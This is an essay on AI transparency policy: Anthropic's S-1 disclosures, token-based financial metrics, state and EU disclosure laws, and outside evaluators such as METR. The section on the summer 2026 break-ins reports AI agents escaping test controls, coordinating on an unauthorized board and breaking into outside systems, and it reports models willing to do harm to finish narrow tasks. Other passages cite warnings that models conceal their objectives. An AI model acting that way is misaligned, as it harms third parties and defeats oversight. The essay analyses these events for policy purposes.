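By December 2025, Anthropic was considering going public. It would first have to file an S-1, the registration statement that contains the prospectus for investors. The SEC can object to omissions in a draft S-1 before any shares are sold. In *Our Anthropic IPO Christmas Wishlist* (2025), the AI Disclosures Project said what it thought Anthropic should disclose.

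The project thought existing rules already required much of the disclosure it wanted, including audited accounts, the terms of the deals with cloud companies, long-term commitments to buy computing power, and the costs of lawsuits such as the one over pirated books, which Anthropic had agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. It also asked for operating metrics, basing its argument on accounting rules for segment reporting, which rely on the figures managers use to decide which lines of business get resources. If Anthropic's managers use refusal rates, jailbreak attempts and harmful outputs in that way, the project reasoned, investors should see them too. Finally, it wanted a "monetization narrative" explaining what Anthropic trains its models to optimize for, including whether it encourages its AI model, Claude, to prolong conversations because longer ones bring in more revenue.

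Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on October 26, 2026, and amended it a week later. The filing contained the company's first public audited accounts, which *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) examines in detail. Revenue rose from $4.6 billion for the whole of 2025 to $33.2 billion between January and September 2026. The net loss for those nine months was $104.0 billion, but $94.3 billion of that came mostly from notes that will convert into shares and whose cost on paper rose with the company's value. The operating loss was $1.3 billion. This example supports the accounting model, because the standard form let outsiders break down a misleading headline number within days.

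Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) discloses who will control the company, starting on its cover page. A company organized by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board. The filing also reports more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, according to *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis generated with ChatGPT.

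Risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also warned that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, which might make it less able to measure how well aligned they are, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the treatment of existential risk brief and thought Anthropic was playing down the danger to sound like a normal company.

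The table compares the project's list with the filing as amended on November 2, for the items on which these readers have reported.

| What the project asked for | What Anthropic provided |
|---|---|
| Audited accounts | Yes, plus unaudited results up to September 2026 |
| Voting control | Yes |
| Terms of the cloud partnerships | In part: more than 40% of revenue comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no figures for each partner, and the computing contracts were still missing |
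| Computing commitments | In part: about $800 billion by Mowshowitz's reckoning, but not how much capacity had arrived or was in use |
| Usage | In part: a count of large customers, but not how much text or other data the models processed for them |
| Safety metrics | Warnings in words, with no rates in the passages on misaligned models that Nolan quotes |
| What the company optimizes for | A business strategy, which Mowshowitz summarizes as using AI to build better AI |

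Anthropic's disclosure was best where the law had long been specific and weaker where the project relied on a broad reading of what is material. The cloud contracts are an exception, since Strauss and O'Reilly think existing rules already required Anthropic to file them. Later amendments may have filled some of the gaps. The SEC declared the registration effective on November 18, and Anthropic priced 980 million shares that day at $83 each, or about $81 billion in all (Anthropic, 2026). Trading began on Nasdaq the next day, and Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the public offering was the largest ever.

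### From harmful outputs to the price of a token

In November 2026, Strauss and O'Reilly singled out two financial gaps in the filing. It lacks detail on the cloud partners, and it doesn't give the number of tokens processed or the revenue and cost per token. Anthropic bills most of its usage-based sales by the token, a small piece of text or other data that a model processes.

These figures matter because Anthropic typically contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Strauss and O'Reilly compare the company to an airline that must pay for its planes whether or not the seats are full. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue grew much faster than computing costs, and Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million. In the third quarter, computing costs grew faster, partly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity, and it lost $567 million. Without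 knowing how much of the capacity is in use, an investor can't easily tell which of those quarters was typical.

Strauss and O'Reilly cite the SEC's rules for oil and gas producers as a precedent. These producers must report how much they produce, the average price they receive and their average cost of production, all under common definitions. The rules are a better model for the 2023 essay's proposal than the cybersecurity rule because they require a particular industry to publish comparable operating metrics regularly, instead of waiting for an incident. Comparable reporting is harder for AI because developers divide text into tokens in different ways, while a barrel is the same size for every producer. Strauss and O'Reilly therefore also ask for a common definition of a token.

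The argument began with *Our Anthropic IPO Christmas Wishlist*, which asked for figures on jailbreak attempts and harmful outputs as well as customer counts. Eleven months later, when they had a real prospectus to criticize, Strauss and O'Reilly led with the economics of computing power, including cost per token. That emphasis made sense in an appeal to the SEC, whose job is to protect investors, and it shows how the choice of regulator affects which disclosures people ask for.

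### Costs to people who own no shares

A prospectus covers how AI could harm a company's shareholders, but not how the company's products could harm everyone else. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, made this objection in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026), four days after Anthropic filed. He found job losses, rogue agents and concentrated power in the risk section, but only as possible costs to Anthropic.

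He compared the filing with a register of 103 AI risks he had assembled with the charity Oxfam. The register includes people in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, doctors in Poland whose skills declined as they came to rely on an algorithm, and workers in Kenya who had the traumatic job of labeling toxic content. Anthropic's prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills.

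Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must by law balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects, and Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served those people. He thinks its reports so far describe effort instead of results. In the new statement, Anthropic would explain who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He argues that shareholders need this information too, because ignoring the cost of checking makes AI look more productive than it is.

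He is right about what a prospectus is for, but his examples show how hard the second document would be to write. The Dutch scandal happened before Claude existed, and the Kenyan workers were labeling text for OpenAI. A company can report its own product's failures more easily than it can trace harm to people through a customer's software. The duty he relies on also doesn't bind ordinary corporations such as Google's parent, Alphabet. Readers would need a common form and an auditor to compare companies' statements, and O'Reilly began with those requirements.

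Strauss and O'Reilly argue for materiality on the grounds that investors, courts and boards already understand it, and that markets will reward careful companies with cheaper capital. Harm to outsiders becomes material once it costs the company money. Anthropic's filing included even extinction, although Strauss and O'Reilly had said a year earlier that stories of runaway AI don't belong in company disclosures. A reasonable investor would presumably want to know about a possible catastrophe that no insurer could pay for.

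But harm disclosed this way is disclosed late, and it matters less to investors as the company grows. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors equaled about a third of its 2025 revenue. The same settlement would have been less than a tenth of its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone, though the authors' losses would have been the same. Courts have refused to set a numerical threshold for materiality, which reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the test is still what matters to an investor.

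Strauss and O'Reilly concede that "No disclosure regime will fix every AI risk." Strauss and colleagues add that corporate reporting cannot fully deal with the opacity of AI models, their unexpected behavior, or the difficulty of tracing a harm to its cause. These concessions are fair, but they cover much of what regulators did not know in 2023. The public learned a great deal from the S-1 about how Anthropic makes and spends money. On safety, the filing contained warnings, some of them remarkable. But from a warning that models are getting better at hiding their objectives, a regulator can't learn how often the company has caught them doing it, or whether that number is rising. Under O'Reilly's original proposal, regulators would have asked for that number every quarter.

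OpenAI will be the next test. It announced on June 8, 2026, that it had submitted a confidential draft S-1, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). In late October, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that the listing was now expected in 2027. The SEC can ask OpenAI for more than Anthropic disclosed, but the public has no right to see OpenAI's accounts until it publishes a prospectus. Strauss and his co-authors wanted to close that gap by undoing the JOBS Act.

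## How transparency laws and outside audits compare with the proposal

On October 30, 2023, half a year after the essay, President Biden signed an executive order requiring some AI developers to report to the government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry. O'Reilly welcomed the order that day based on the White House's summary, but he already thought it required too little. Under the order, developers would report the results of their red-team tests. He also wanted them to name the sources of their training data, say whether they trained on what users typed, and report the operating metrics they used themselves. His examples included which uses and users a company bans, how it enforces the bans, and what new weaknesses it finds after release.

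He was much harsher once he had read the full text. The duty applied only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. No model on the market had reached that threshold, so companies had nothing to report about ChatGPT or its rivals. He concluded that the big companies had "hit a home run". He said the threshold was orders of magnitude above any current model, but that was an exaggeration, since the research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about a fifth of that amount. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that covered developers report every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

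In July 2023 O'Reilly also joined the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in proposing something simpler, a national registry of large AI models. Developers would register their models with the government and supply basic facts about them. A government needs to know which models exist and who is responsible for them before it can ask for quarterly figures, and a registry provides that information. A registry also needs a size threshold, like the one O'Reilly disliked in the executive order, though the government could set it low enough to cover models already in use.

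### What the laws require

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Their developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the models to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data using a European Commission template. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Most large developers signed a voluntary code of practice, though Meta refused. The code sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

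The training-data template is a standard form that covers one item on O'Reilly's 2023 list. But it describes what went into a model, and he mainly wanted to know how companies run their products afterwards.

California's frontier law took effect in January 2026. It applies most fully to developers that have passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the office a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, put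 the maximum fine at $1 million per violation.

New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois has since passed a law too. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

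A safety framework is a plan that each company writes for itself, so two companies could both comply while using different tests for the same danger. The Center for Democracy and Technology had already pointed out in comments to California's AI working group that such differences make direct comparison difficult (CDT, 2025). The quarterly summaries come closest to O'Reilly's timetable, but they go to an emergency office rather than to the public, and the law doesn't specify any figures they must include.

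### Voluntary reports and a proposal modeled on the SEC

Disclosures under voluntary schemes are also hard to compare. The G7's Hiroshima process invites companies to describe how they reduce the risks of advanced AI. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) studied its first round for the Brookings Institution and found that its flexibility attracted a diverse group of participants but limited how well their reports could be compared.

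Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a July draft from a nonprofit that brings together technology companies and civil society groups, suggests what any company might say about AI in its financial and sustainability reports. One suggested question, about which metrics inform the decisions of executives and the board, is close to what O'Reilly proposes. But the draft creates no new standard or requirement. It describes metrics for AI's effects as in "the early stages of development" and leaves each company to judge which are worth publishing. It goes beyond securities law by covering what is material to people, society and the environment as well as to investors.

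Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which checks whether each developer discloses 100 items about how it builds its models, what they can do and how people use them. In the third edition, from December 2025, the 13 companies averaged 41 points, down from 58 in 2024, though some of the fall reflects changes to the items. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. This wide spread on the same list suggests that voluntary disclosure depends heavily on the company. A company earns the point for publishing a figure even if the figure is bad, so a high score is not evidence of a safe product.

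The proposal most like O'Reilly's comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. In October 2026 it proposed making large developers disclose whether and how much they use their own AI to develop new models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from August, had described how such reporting could work. Developers would file every quarter, and within four business days of a material change, modeled on the SEC's quarterly report and 8-K. They would have to report figures an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous AI work and the share of that work that a human reviews. Companies' own estimates, such as the hours of researchers' time the AI replaced, could only supplement these figures.

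ARI would keep most of the filings confidential, with public summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight. Regulators would get comparable numbers, but few of those numbers would be public, which would limit the market scrutiny O'Reilly wanted. ARI names the SEC's forms as its model. There is no evidence that O'Reilly's essay influenced the blueprint or any of the laws.

| | Who reports | What | To whom | Standard form | Who checks |
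|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Reilly's 2023 design | AI companies, including ones too small to file with the SEC | Operating metrics | Regulators and the public | Yes, from a body like FASB | Outside auditors |
| 2023 executive order (revoked) | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Training plans, model security, red-team results | Commerce Department | Never finished | No outside auditor |
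| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the largest | Documentation, training data, serious incidents | AI Office, business customers, public in part | For the training-data summary | AI Office, with some outside evaluation under the code |
| California | Large frontier developers | Safety framework, model reports, incidents, internal-use risks | Public and a state office | No common metrics | Attorney general can sue, but no required audit |
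| Partnership on AI draft | Any company, voluntarily | Whatever is material about AI | Investors and the public | No | Nobody new |
| ARI blueprint | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations that spend $100 million a year on training | Automation of AI research and human review of it | Federal government, mostly in confidence | Yes, by regulation | Government examiners, later joined by accredited firms |

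None of the laws in the table requires comparable operating metrics. Legislators have instead chosen plans, documentation and incident reports, which are easier to specify because they don't depend on an agreed way to count harmful outputs.

*AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) suggests another way to get a common form, in which each AI system would carry a machine-readable label with figures on bias, energy use and the origin of its data. The precedent is the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that spread after the US government began to require it from suppliers. Government purchasing requirements could spread the reporting of operating metrics in the same way, without a general reporting law. But the label would let a company choose between several measures of bias, so two labels might not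 be comparable.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in a cybersecurity test had bypassed its controls, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

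Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and on July 30 reported three cases in which Claude models had entered real companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had missed a set of records. In August, while gathering material for METR, the company found a fourth break-in, from January. It widened the search to roughly 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, a misconfiguration had connected the test to the internet, although the models had been told it was a simulation.

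If both companies had been filing the reports O'Reilly proposed in 2023, the break-ins would not have appeared in the rates of harmful outputs and jailbreaks. Those rates cover customers' use of a released product, and these models were being tested without the product's safeguards. A rate of break-ins per test record would not have helped much either. Anthropic found one break-in in 47,000 records in its first search and one in 120 million in its last, and both rates would round to zero in a quarterly table.

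It would have been more useful for Anthropic to report how closely it monitored its tests, such as the share that anyone checked for unexpected internet access. Anthropic took about seven months to notice the January break-in, and a low number could have prompted questions well before July. O'Reilly was already asking for this kind of information in 2025, when he listed monitoring and response among the things AI policy neglects. He also wanted companies at least to keep their data, as airlines do with black boxes. The episode supports that request, since Anthropic could find an old break-in only because it still had the records.

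Incident reports can explain why something went wrong, which a rate does not. Anthropic's account disclosed that one outside partner had built all four tests, so other developers that used the same partner knew to check their own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models, which reasoned their way past warning signs and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Finding these causes requires reading the records. But a reporting duty works only if somebody notices the event and it meets the legal definition of an incident.

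Merken and Scarcella found no general duty under US federal law for a company to disclose dangerous behavior it discovers in an AI model. A developer that sees alarming behavior in a test may have no clear obligation to tell the public unless there is a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or a rule for its industry. The SEC's four-day disclosure rule covers only public companies, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was public in July.

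California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow as well. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. Anthropic's four cases probably fall outside the definition, and whether OpenAI's does is debatable.

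Congress is considering several bills. One introduced in the House in June would require developers to report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). A bipartisan Senate bill would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies, according to Gold's September report, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026). President Trump opposes federal legislation. On September 29, he and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, instead announced commitments to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce the commitments.

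### Outside evaluators and financial auditors

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions, partly because the company's monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop serious harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR using the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

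This is some of the best evidence for giving auditors real access, as O'Reilly's design does. A careful reader of the public report would have judged the monitoring too favorably, and further reading would not have corrected that.

The terms of auditors' access have changed quickly. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any of it, though it did neither. Under an arrangement it announced on October 15, six METR staff get access much like an employee's, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot block their reports. OpenAI announced in November that it would admit METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

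Companies can still redact much of the evidence in an outside audit. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose the removal. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Readers can see that METR and Anthropic disagree on an important point but can't fully judge who is right.

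Financial auditors are not perfectly independent either, since the client pays them. But the law requires listed companies to have an audit, and the auditor may not own the client's shares. The company cannot edit the auditor's opinion. If it dismisses its auditor, it must report this in an 8-K filing, and the auditor can publicly dispute the company's explanation. AI companies, by contrast, admit evaluators by agreement, and no federal law requires them to replace one they dismiss.

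Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants. He is right that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. But he wrote in September, and the reviews that followed were more critical than one would expect from an evaluator merely protecting its friends.

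An auditor checks figures against GAAP, while METR judges whether an argument about risk is convincing, with no agreed standard to apply. METR's task is more ambitious, and two competent evaluators could reach different answers from the same evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, which asks for comparable reports and third-party audits without saying what must exist before either can work. ARI would have the government do the examining at first, because it sees no healthy market of independent verifiers. Later, the government would supervise private firms as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises auditors, and route their fees through a public fund so that developers didn't pay them directly.

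### Whether disclosure changes anything

All of this assumes that somebody acts on what companies disclose. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that people usually don't. They looked at fields such as loans, medical consent and consumer contracts, where the law requires disclosures to help ordinary people make unfamiliar decisions. Most people don't read them, and many who do can't use them. Legislators keep requiring more anyway, because disclosure costs the government little, offends few people, and lets legislators appear to have dealt with the problem.

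O'Reilly has a fair answer to the objection that people don't read disclosures, since his reports are for regulators, auditors and investors, who read such documents as part of their jobs. He has less of an answer to the objection that a disclosure law could easily satisfy the public demand for action without changing anything else.

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued that being able to see inside an algorithmic system doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand or change it. They said transparency may accomplish nothing if nobody has the power to act on what it reveals, and that a company can hide what matters by releasing too much. They also warned that a system may change after someone has inspected it. Regular reports would help with that last problem, but not with the lack of power. METR, for example, can find Anthropic's evidence inadequate when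 it reviews the company, but it can't make Anthropic do anything about it.

People who favor licensing or mandatory testing before release think the government needs the power to require it now. If a model could help someone cause mass deaths, a quarterly report on its misuse would come too late. The 2023 essay allowed for stricter rules for irreversible decisions, so the disagreement is about how many decisions are irreversible.

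The United States has already moved some way toward licensing without a statute. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. This system can stop a release, which no disclosure law can do, but the public can't check whether it stops the right ones.

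Testing before release would not have prevented the summer's break-ins, because they happened during tests. A license would have helped only if it also covered what developers do with models inside the company. ARI covers internal use for this reason, and would let senior officials halt dangerous work for 72 hours before they had to go to court.

O'Reilly's reply to both objections is that disclosure comes first and other rules can build on it. He wrote in 2025 that it was too early for strict rules on what AI companies may do, but that governments should already be collecting the information they would later wish they had. AEI likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The reply is persuasive if there is a mechanism for turning disclosures into later rules. ARI's blueprint provides one by using findings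 from examinations and filings to regularly revise binding safety standards.

Under California's law, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. It doesn't have to do this for the definition of a critical safety incident, so if California wants the next break-in during a test to be reported, legislators will probably have to revise that definition themselves.
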